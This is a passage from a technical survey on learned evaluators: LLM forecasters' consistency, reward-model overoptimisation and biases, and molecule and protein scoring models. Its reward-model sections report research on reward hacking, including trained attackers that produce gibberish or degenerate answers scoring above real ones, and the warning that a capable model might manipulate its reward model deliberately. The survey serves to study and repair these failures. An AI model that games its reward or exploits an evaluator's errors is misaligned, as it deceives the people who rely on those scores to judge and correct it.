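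An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why the gain can be small. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction, measured by squared distance, is to set both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this improves the forecast for the larger margin but worsens the one for the smaller margin, which was exactly right. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Making the smallest change can never increase the total squared error against the true probabilities, but it can give a worse answer to a user who asked about only one of the margins.

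Yuan and colleagues tried to do better by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They gave GPT-5.1 a search engine and grouped related questions, but had it answer each question separately. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read each group's forecasts and reasoning and revise each probability. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency and discouraged large changes. On 1,587 questions from May to July 2026, the revisions reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

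Adjusting the forecasts just enough to remove every contradiction improved the score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts of each question improved it by 6.6%, although many contradictions remained. Training Qwen without GPT-5.1's reasoning reduced its improvement from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the evidence GPT-5.1 gathered for the related questions, and little from consistency itself.

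### The best forecasting models of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the models were competing against old forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable.

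Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking in summer 2026. The best AI forecasters are thus about as good as human experts.

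One exception may be questions of the form "if A happens, will B?". Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the models were still behind top superforecasters on them. In Paleka and colleagues' experiment, consistency on these conditional forecasts also predicted accuracy better than consistency on other kinds of forecasts did.

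There is less evidence on whether the newest forecasters are consistent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but he gives no test results, and he works with Preseen, a company that builds such forecasters. GPT-5.1 with search did not reliably follow this rule in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Its average squared error was the same as if its probabilities for each question and its negation had added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of the specialised systems that match professional forecasters.

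Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 more recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but did not give them a search engine. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a given range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of them, each in a separate session.

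In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a fall of up to one standard deviation and a 38.33% chance of a rise of up to the same size. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave an 81.67% chance of either happening. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the largest profit a trader can guarantee at fixed prices when the tickets bought and sold add up to at most one.

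The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B did better than both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so a newer or more capable model is not necessarily more consistent. The Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91).

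This is the strongest published link between consistency and accuracy, but it may not hold for other subjects. Daily stock returns are almost unpredictable, so a good forecast stays close to how often past returns landed in each range. A forecaster who copies those frequencies is automatically consistent and about as accurate as anyone can be. Forecasters can't use this shortcut for elections and wars. The training data for some of the newer models may also have included the stock prices, which would distort their accuracy scores.

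Consistency is a useful way to compare models on questions that will take years to resolve, but I would not substitute it for accuracy.

The correlations hold across models, but they do not show which of a single model's forecasts are wrong. They can also disappear when someone optimises for consistency. For example, the negation correction made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts worse.

### What carries over from chess

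The method used to test chess engines for inconsistency also works on language models that make forecasts, but there is little evidence that the inconsistencies share a cause. Some causes of inconsistency in language models have no counterpart in a chess engine. When Andrews and Sarkar added the remark "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" to their questions, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became much less consistent. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a measurable effect. The model gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so randomness was not the main reason for its contradictions.

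Both kinds of evaluator may contradict themselves because they judge each input separately. Leela does not compare a position with its rotated version, and a language model usually answers related questions in different sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one request, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared. Training may also contribute if it scores each answer separately and never penalises contradictions. But this kind of training can also make forecasts more consistent, as it did in an experiment cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that trained a model on the outcomes of events without targeting consistency.

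As with Leela's contradictions, nobody has shown that these are blind spots. Forecasters may have a blind spot about AI progress, though. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one by then. Some experts he mentions doubt that there is a general problem. If there is one, human forecasters share it, so it is probably not specific to neural networks. Consistency checks could easily miss it, since giving 5% to a solution and 95% to no solution is consistent.

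## Reward models: training against a learned score

When a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the chatbot trained on its scores learns to give more answers of that kind. Ordinary chatbot training can therefore exploit a reward model's errors, much as the attack on KataGo exploited KataGo's, even though the developers are not trying to make the reward model fail. Forecasters differ in this respect, because overrating an event does not make it more likely.

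### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. They train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the formula from the first section, which is known as the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a three-point lead to 95%. Training minimises the average of −ln P over the choices people made. For a single choice, this loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself.

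The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training maximises

average score − λ × KL.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average, over the answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 100 times, the KL is ln 100, or about 4.6. The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer its starting probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

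Another method, called best-of-n, uses a reward model without training the chatbot. The chatbot writes n answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

### Why optimising a score selects its errors

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 equally good answers. The reward model scores each one at its true quality plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to nearly zero across the 1,000 answers, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the answer with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error.

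Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single error is below x standard deviations. All 1,000 errors are below x with probability Φ(x)^1000. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.99931, so the median of the largest error is 3.2. Its mean, computed numerically, is 3.24. Best-of-1,000 therefore picks an answer overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations. The same arithmetic applies when a chemist picks the top-scoring molecule from a large library.

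Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an argument that shows how this grows with the number of answers. Let Z be the largest of n errors, and pick any positive number t. Then e^(tZ) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all n answers, and each term of that sum averages e^(t²/2). The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most n × e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, gives

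average of Z ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2.

The bound is tightest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). For 1,000 answers the bound is 3.7, a little above the exact average overrating of 3.24. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, so a million answers would raise the average overrating only to about 4.9.

Picking the highest score does no harm in this example, because every answer is equally good. If the answers differ in quality, it selects for both quality and error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that when both are normally distributed, they contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, the best of 1,000 answers scores 4.6 on average, and half of that is real quality, so the user still gets a much better answer than a random one. With errors like these, more optimisation always improves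 the answer.

For optimisation to make answers worse, the errors must be concentrated on bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The chatbot starts by giving a good answer (acceptability 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the bad answer has this feature, to the full extent of 1. The three scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for the best possible result gives these shares:

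| Penalty weight λ | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | under 1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, the chatbot mostly shifts from mediocre answers to good ones, but with a weak penalty it mostly gives the bad answer. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would miss when the answers start to get worse. The reward model would also have looked useful before training, because it ranks the two common answers correctly.

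Not every imperfect reward model leads to this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no damage. The paper also reports that Khalaf and colleagues found quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

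### Gold and proxy scores

Measuring the decline with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its scores gold and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, holding out a tenth for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

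As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL from the starting model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce them. For best-of-n, the KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

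Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (a KL of 6.25), which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.2 and the gold score falls to 1.16. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 (a KL of 20), and falls to 0.8 by d = 10.

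These curves are averages over many questions, and results on single questions are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters correctly picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100 it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48). The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, and it leaves out cases where human labellers choose the wrong answer.

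Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and showed less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, cite the finding on size and data backwards, as though increasing either made overoptimisation worse.

The size of the language model being optimised mattered little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a more capable model might one day manipulate its reward model deliberately, which could break the pattern.

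### What later experiments added

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL the developer allows. Each part of the formula is a separate limit. A small K keeps the chatbot from being very selective, and a small M means that the reward model has little information to select on. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further drift brings no real improvement and risks overoptimisation.

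They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

Researchers have also found overoptimisation in newer kinds of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rubric rewards, where a grader scores each answer against a list of criteria. In one medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, sometimes before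 the first pass through the data is complete.

### Biases and contradictory rankings

Some of the errors that optimisation exposes are easy to describe. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for such biases in five reward models, four of which were at or near the top of the field.

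One of their tests used school maths problems, whose answers anyone can check. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one padded to more than twice that length. The oldest of the five models did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

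All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. These biases are close to blind spots as defined earlier, since the misjudged answers share a feature and the error recurs. But they are milder than KataGo's misjudgment of rings, because the feature shifts the score without determining it.

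A reward model can also contradict itself by ranking answer a above answer b, then reversing the order when someone rewrites both without changing which is better. At least one of the two rankings must be wrong, and consistency checks for chess engines and forecasters rely on the same reasoning. A model that gives each answer a single score cannot rank three answers in a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a, because numbers always have an order.

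*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models by applying 28 kinds of rewriting to RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known winners. The rewrites included paraphrasing answers, adding typos, putting quotation marks around the text and renaming variables in code. Accuracy fell for every kind of model, and for some rewrites it dropped below chance. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

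In RewardBench's maths questions, the correct answers all present the final result in one format and the wrong ones all use another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had been relying partly on the format. Their results on paraphrased answers are harder to interpret, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some answers.

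### Searching for answers that score too high

A fixed list of rewrites finds only the weaknesses that its designers thought of, so other researchers train a language model to search for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewarded an attacking model for writing answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. The second model is a less expensive substitute for a human judge, and strong disagreement between the two reward models suggests that the target is wrong.

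Researchers attacked three of the best reward models of the time and asked people to compare the answers produced by the attacks with ordinary ones, all unlabelled. People judged that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for its Nemotron 340B. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation.

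For comparison, the researchers trained a chatbot against each reward model in the ordinary way, but for three times the optimal time. People judged that the reward model had erred on only 18% to 24% of the resulting answers. This ordinary overtraining mostly produced decent answers with quirks such as too much formatting, and it turned up far fewer bad errors than a search designed to find them.

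Zhang and colleagues searched outside readable text. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, using only the scores of its target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The attacking model produced gibberish. In two versions of the experiment, with 800 outputs each, 97.6% and 100% of the outputs scored above GPT-5's answer to the same request. The average scores were 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5. Against a related reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3, the success rates were 97.9% and 92.9%.

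Random gibberish scored badly, averaging −3.4 with the Llama-based model and never beating GPT-5. So the reward model does not overrate gibberish in general, and testing it on random gibberish would not have revealed a problem. Only a search that used the scores as feedback found gibberish that it overrates. The result is a severe case of exploitability but not clearly a blind spot, because Zhang and colleagues did not identify a feature that separates the overrated gibberish from the rest.

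Researchers can also search for explanations of a reward model's scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from pairs of answers that a reward model and people rank differently, and proposes features that might explain the model's ranking. It keeps a feature only if adding it to the answers or removing it changes the scores as predicted. A developer can act on such an explanation more easily than on a collection of strange answers.

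### Repairs

Researchers can use the errors a search finds as training data. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs of answers to the training data, with the attacker's answer in each pair marked as worse, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then trained a new attacker against that model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, although their best answers were only slightly better. The process took about three times as much computation as standard training.

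This repair looks more successful than the defence of KataGo, where newly trained adversaries kept winning after nine rounds, but Bukharin and colleagues tested it against a narrower attack. Their attacker writes readable text and can find only errors on which two reward models disagree. They also found that adding more than about 1,000 attacking answers made the trained chatbot worse, perhaps because those answers were too similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on their gibberish as a defence but have not tried it.

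Wu and colleagues penalised the reward model during training whenever it gave an answer and its paraphrase different scores. On ordinary chat questions, rewriting lowered a standard model's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points but the new model's by only 7.9. The improvement extended to kinds of rewriting that were not in the training data, whereas instructing GPT-4 to respect one rule of probability had not reliably helped with others. Accuracy on the original chat questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Even so, when the new model and a standard reward model each picked the best of 64 answers, another language model preferred the new model's picks more often.

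Fein and colleagues edited the finished model instead of changing its training. They measured how its internal activations differ between, for example, hedged and plain answers, and subtracted that difference before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers, with little effect on accuracy. Like the intervention on Leela's activations, the result is also causal evidence about where those biases arise. The same method did little to reduce flattery or the preference for particular language models' writing styles, which suggests that these errors do not depend on a single internal signal.

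A chatbot and its reward model can share a weakness, so that the chatbot writes a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a high score. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for such cases, retrains the reward model on them and then retrains the chatbot. The reward model is retrained first because training the chatbot against the unrepaired scores would reinforce the failure. The paper reports that this made the chatbot substantially safer and no less capable.

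### Do errors carry over to other reward models?

An answer that fools one reward model often fails to fool another. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. But their method makes this result likely. When they attacked Skywork's model and Nemotron 340B, they kept only answers that a second reward model, Llama-Nemotron 70B, scored low. This excluded any error that the attacked model shared with Llama-Nemotron.

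*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a bias specific to one reward model. In 77% of cases, that model gave the higher score to the version of an answer that contained the keyword "AI", while four reward models from other developers more often gave the higher score to the version without it.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found much stronger transfer. The researchers trained a model to write introductory instructions that raised the scores one language-model judge gave a chatbot's answers. Three other judges, from OpenAI and Anthropic, also gave these answers their highest scores. This search did not require a second judge to disagree, so it could find features that many judges reward. The result shows a shared error only to the extent that the answers did not actually improve.

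The method transfers more easily. Zhang and colleagues' procedure worked on both reward models they tried, producing different gibberish for each. Both models came from the same developer and had the same kind of training, so the result is weaker evidence about reward models in general than success on two independently developed models would be.

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from comparing reward models built on different language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about love and friendship. In one pair that the same developer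 trained on the same comparisons, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases, using the same comparisons and settings. The difference remained, and they also found it in the word probabilities of the original language models. There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, so the differences are not evaluation errors. But few studies of shared causes isolate a single feature as this experiment does. KataGo cannot share the cause it identifies, because KataGo's network learned from its own games and was never a language model.

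### Point by point against KataGo

The table compares the main attack on KataGo with the two attacks on reward models.

| | KataGo | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target change during the attack? | no | no |
| What the attacker can use | the network's output for any position | the target's scores; Bukharin and colleagues also used a second reward model |
| Computing budget | 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's own training | about 8 GPU-days for one attacker (Bukharin and colleagues) |
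| Is the target superhuman? | yes | no |
| Who can see the error? | amateur players, and anyone once the game ends | any reader, if the answer is gibberish |
| What limits the attacker? | the rules of Go | usually a penalty for drift, which Zhang and colleagues switched off |

In both cases the target stays frozen while the attacker learns, which gives the attacker time to find a single error and practise exploiting it. Chatbot developers can avoid this by collecting new comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers do this k times at equal intervals, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. With the illustrative values used above and four reward models, the score at d = 4.5 would rise from 1.8 to 4.3. This estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model is as good a guide as the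 first. In Go, retraining KataGo between attacks helped but did not remove the weakness.

The amounts of computation are hard to compare. Eight GPU-days is far less than the attack on KataGo used, but it is six times what Bukharin and colleagues needed to train one of their reward models from an existing language model. Neither figure includes the computation used to build that language model, which was far greater.

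The attacks on KataGo and on reward models differ most in the strength of the target. KataGo shows that an evaluator can be far better than people on average and still make errors that an amateur would avoid. A reward model learns to predict people's choices and is not better than people at judging answers, so attacks on reward models cannot show this. They do show that a model can rank high on a benchmark and still make very large errors.

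The errors can also be harder to notice than one might expect. Anyone can reject gibberish, but a language model used as a judge may not. People confirmed 83% of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on Llama-Nemotron, whereas Meta's Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. When a reward model overrates a confident wrong answer, a person has to know the subject to notice, while in Go the final result settles who won.

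The penalty for drift makes the gibberish attack unlikely to occur by accident. Suppose a gibberish answer is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the starting chatbot would give each token a probability of one in a thousand. A chatbot that always wrote this answer would have a KL of 2,000 × ln 1,000, or about 13,800. In Zhang and colleagues' more successful experiment, gibberish scored 26 points more than GPT-5's answers on average. At λ = 0.1 the penalty would be 1,380 points, far more than that gain. The gain would exceed the penalty only if λ were below about 0.002.

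The penalty does much less to prevent bad answers that the chatbot already gives now and then. If it originally gave an answer 2% of the time, giving that answer every time incurs a penalty of only λ × ln 50, or 0.4 points at λ = 0.1. Long-winded, apologetic and overconfident answers are common enough to incur only a small penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. The adversary that beat KataGo was trained without such a penalty. It started from random weights and could play any legal move, so it did not matter how rarely rings appear in normal games.

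## Molecules and proteins: learned scores checked against chemistry and physics

Chemistry offers a firmer check on a learned score than people's opinions of a chatbot's answers do. If a model predicts that a molecule will block a protein, a laboratory can make the molecule and test whether it does. A tester can reject some predictions without an experiment, such as a structure with two atoms in the same place.

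Some of these models are also very good. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand, and its position and orientation there are its pose. Laboratories can measure poses by crystallising the protein and ligand together. Docking programs predict poses by trying many and scoring each with an approximate formula for the forces between atoms. Co-folding models, neural networks trained on measured structures, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together.

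*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites results for AlphaFold 3, a co-folding model from Google DeepMind. AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (slightly more than the length of a carbon-carbon bond) of their measured pose, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When researchers specified the binding pocket, AlphaFold 3 reached 93% and the docking program AutoDock Vina about 60%. Chemists use docking programs for this task, so AlphaFold 3 probably also outperforms experts who have only the older tools.

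### Generating molecules with a high predicted activity

A simpler kind of model predicts only whether a molecule will be active, meaning that it affects a particular protein. Chemists train it on molecules already tested in laboratories. A common choice is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify the molecule as active or inactive. The score is the share of trees that classify it as active. The model receives each molecule as a fingerprint, a list of zeros and ones that records which small arrangements of atoms it contains.

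A generator then searches for molecules with high scores. It may be a genetic algorithm, like the one that searched for Leela's contradictions, or a neural network that writes molecules as text and trains repeatedly on its own highest-scoring output. Either way, the search favours molecules that the activity model overrates, just as picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours those that a reward model overrates.

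### Control models

Finding out how many generated molecules a model has overrated would take a lot of laboratory work. Renz and colleagues proposed a test that takes less work in 2019. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto describe and repeat it in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022). Renz and colleagues divided the tested molecules into two halves and trained three random forests. They trained the first on one half, and the generator optimised its score. They trained the second, the model control, on the same half but with a different random seed. They trained the third, the data control, on the other half.

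The three models were about equally accurate, and chemists usually treat such models as interchangeable. If a generated molecule has the features that make molecules active, all three should score it highly. If only the model whose score was optimised does, the high score probably comes from a quirk of that model or its data.

Renz and colleagues ran three generators on data for three proteins. The optimised score kept rising, while the control scores ended up much lower and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the optimised model. They recommended stopping once the control scores stop rising, although this means holding back data that could have improved the model.

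Langevin and colleagues replied that nobody had checked whether the three models agreed on ordinary molecules. They set aside a tenth of the data, added variants of those molecules made by a standard method of medicinal chemistry, and scored both sets. The models already disagreed on these molecules. Among those that the optimised model scored highest, its scores differed from the data control's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the protein EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimised model and below 0.2 with the data control. A generator that stayed close to the original data would therefore also have produced a large gap.

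They then estimated how large a gap to expect. For each generated molecule, they found set-aside molecules with a similar optimised score and randomly sampled from those molecules' control scores. The generated molecules' control scores did not fall below the resulting range, so the existing disagreement between the models was enough to explain the gap.

That disagreement probably came from a shortage of data. The EGFR set had 842 molecules, of which only 40 were active, so each model learned what an active molecule looks like from about 20 examples. Many models fit so few examples equally well but disagree about which new molecules are best.

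Langevin and colleagues also built models whose predictions agreed from the start. For the enzyme ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one molecule from each pair in each half. For the protein JAK2, they used more trees and prevented the trees from fitting single molecules. The control scores then stayed close to the optimised score. But they also changed which molecules the generators started from, so the experiment doesn't show how much the better models contributed.

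The two explanations overlap, because picking molecules by score favours those the model overrates, whether they come from a generator or a catalogue. Langevin and colleagues showed that the models had such errors before any generator ran, but they acknowledge that the generators may still have exploited biases.

A control model tests whether an input transfers, in the sense used for Go. The errors it exposes differ from model to model, since a model trained on the other half of the same data does not share them. By contrast, engines from several developers share KataGo's misjudgment of rings.

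Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the improved set-up, the text-based generator still produced molecules that were useless as drugs, with strings of nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. The controls could not reveal this because all three models used the same fingerprints and predicted only activity, not whether anyone could make the molecule or use it as a drug.

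A control model of a different design should share fewer errors. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compares Boltz-2, a co-folding model that also predicts how strongly a ligand binds, with a model that takes only the ligand as input. The two models agreed on only one of four proteins, MMP8, for which the public database of protein structures contains ligands similar to the test molecules. They may have agreed because both had learned from similar examples, which would not make them reliable on new kinds of molecules.

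### Newer generators and hand-written scores

Later work supports the view that the scoring model is a large part of the problem. Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, repeatedly simulated generated molecules with quantum chemistry and retrained their model on the results. Only the retrained model generated molecules with properties beyond the range of the original data, by up to 0.44 standard deviations. Its accuracy at classifying unfamiliar molecules improved by 79%. Chatbot developers do something similar when they collect new comparisons of a chatbot's latest answers.

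Generators also exploit scores that aren't learned, such as docking scores. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a generator that optimised only a docking score and produced heavy, greasy molecules. Such molecules bind to many proteins and dissolve poorly. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a generator may add long, flexible carbon chains because each extra contact with the protein raises the docking score.

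These errors share a recognisable feature, so they are closer to a blind spot than the disagreements between random forests are. Chemists can guard against them by limiting a molecule's size and greasiness, as *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends. But the formula behind a docking score comes from physics, so neural networks and self-play cannot be the cause of these errors.

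### Altering the binding site

Masters and colleagues tested whether the co-folding models AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 use the physics of binding or mainly recognise familiar proteins. They altered a protein or its ligand so that the two should no longer fit, then checked whether the predicted pose changed. This is a consistency check based on a rule from physics.

Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of the binding pocket hold ATP's negatively charged phosphates in place. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the researchers replaced the 11 in CDK2 that touch ATP. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts. Another used phenylalanine, a bulky, oily amino acid that fills the pocket. The last replaced each amino acid with one of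 very different size and polarity.

They also altered ligands. In one test, they replaced ATP's phosphates with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. In another, they attached methyl groups to glucose, making it bulkier and preventing it from forming the bonds that hold it in its protein.

To check their expectations, the researchers simulated the forces between the atoms and estimated how often each ligand would stay bound. The table compares the simulations with the models' predictions.

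| Protein and ligand | Bound in simulation | Predicted pose |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 61% | all four models place ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% | all four keep ATP there |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 keep ATP fully inside; the others shift it but still favour the pocket |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0% | all four keep ATP there |
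| ATP with one positive charge | 0% | all four barely change the pose |
| ATP with three positive charges | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 move it partly out; the others barely change it |
| Glucose, unaltered | 91% | all four find the pocket |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Chai-1 moves it out; the others barely change the pose |
| Glucose, fully methylated | 0% | Boltz-1 keeps it close to its original place; the others move it out |

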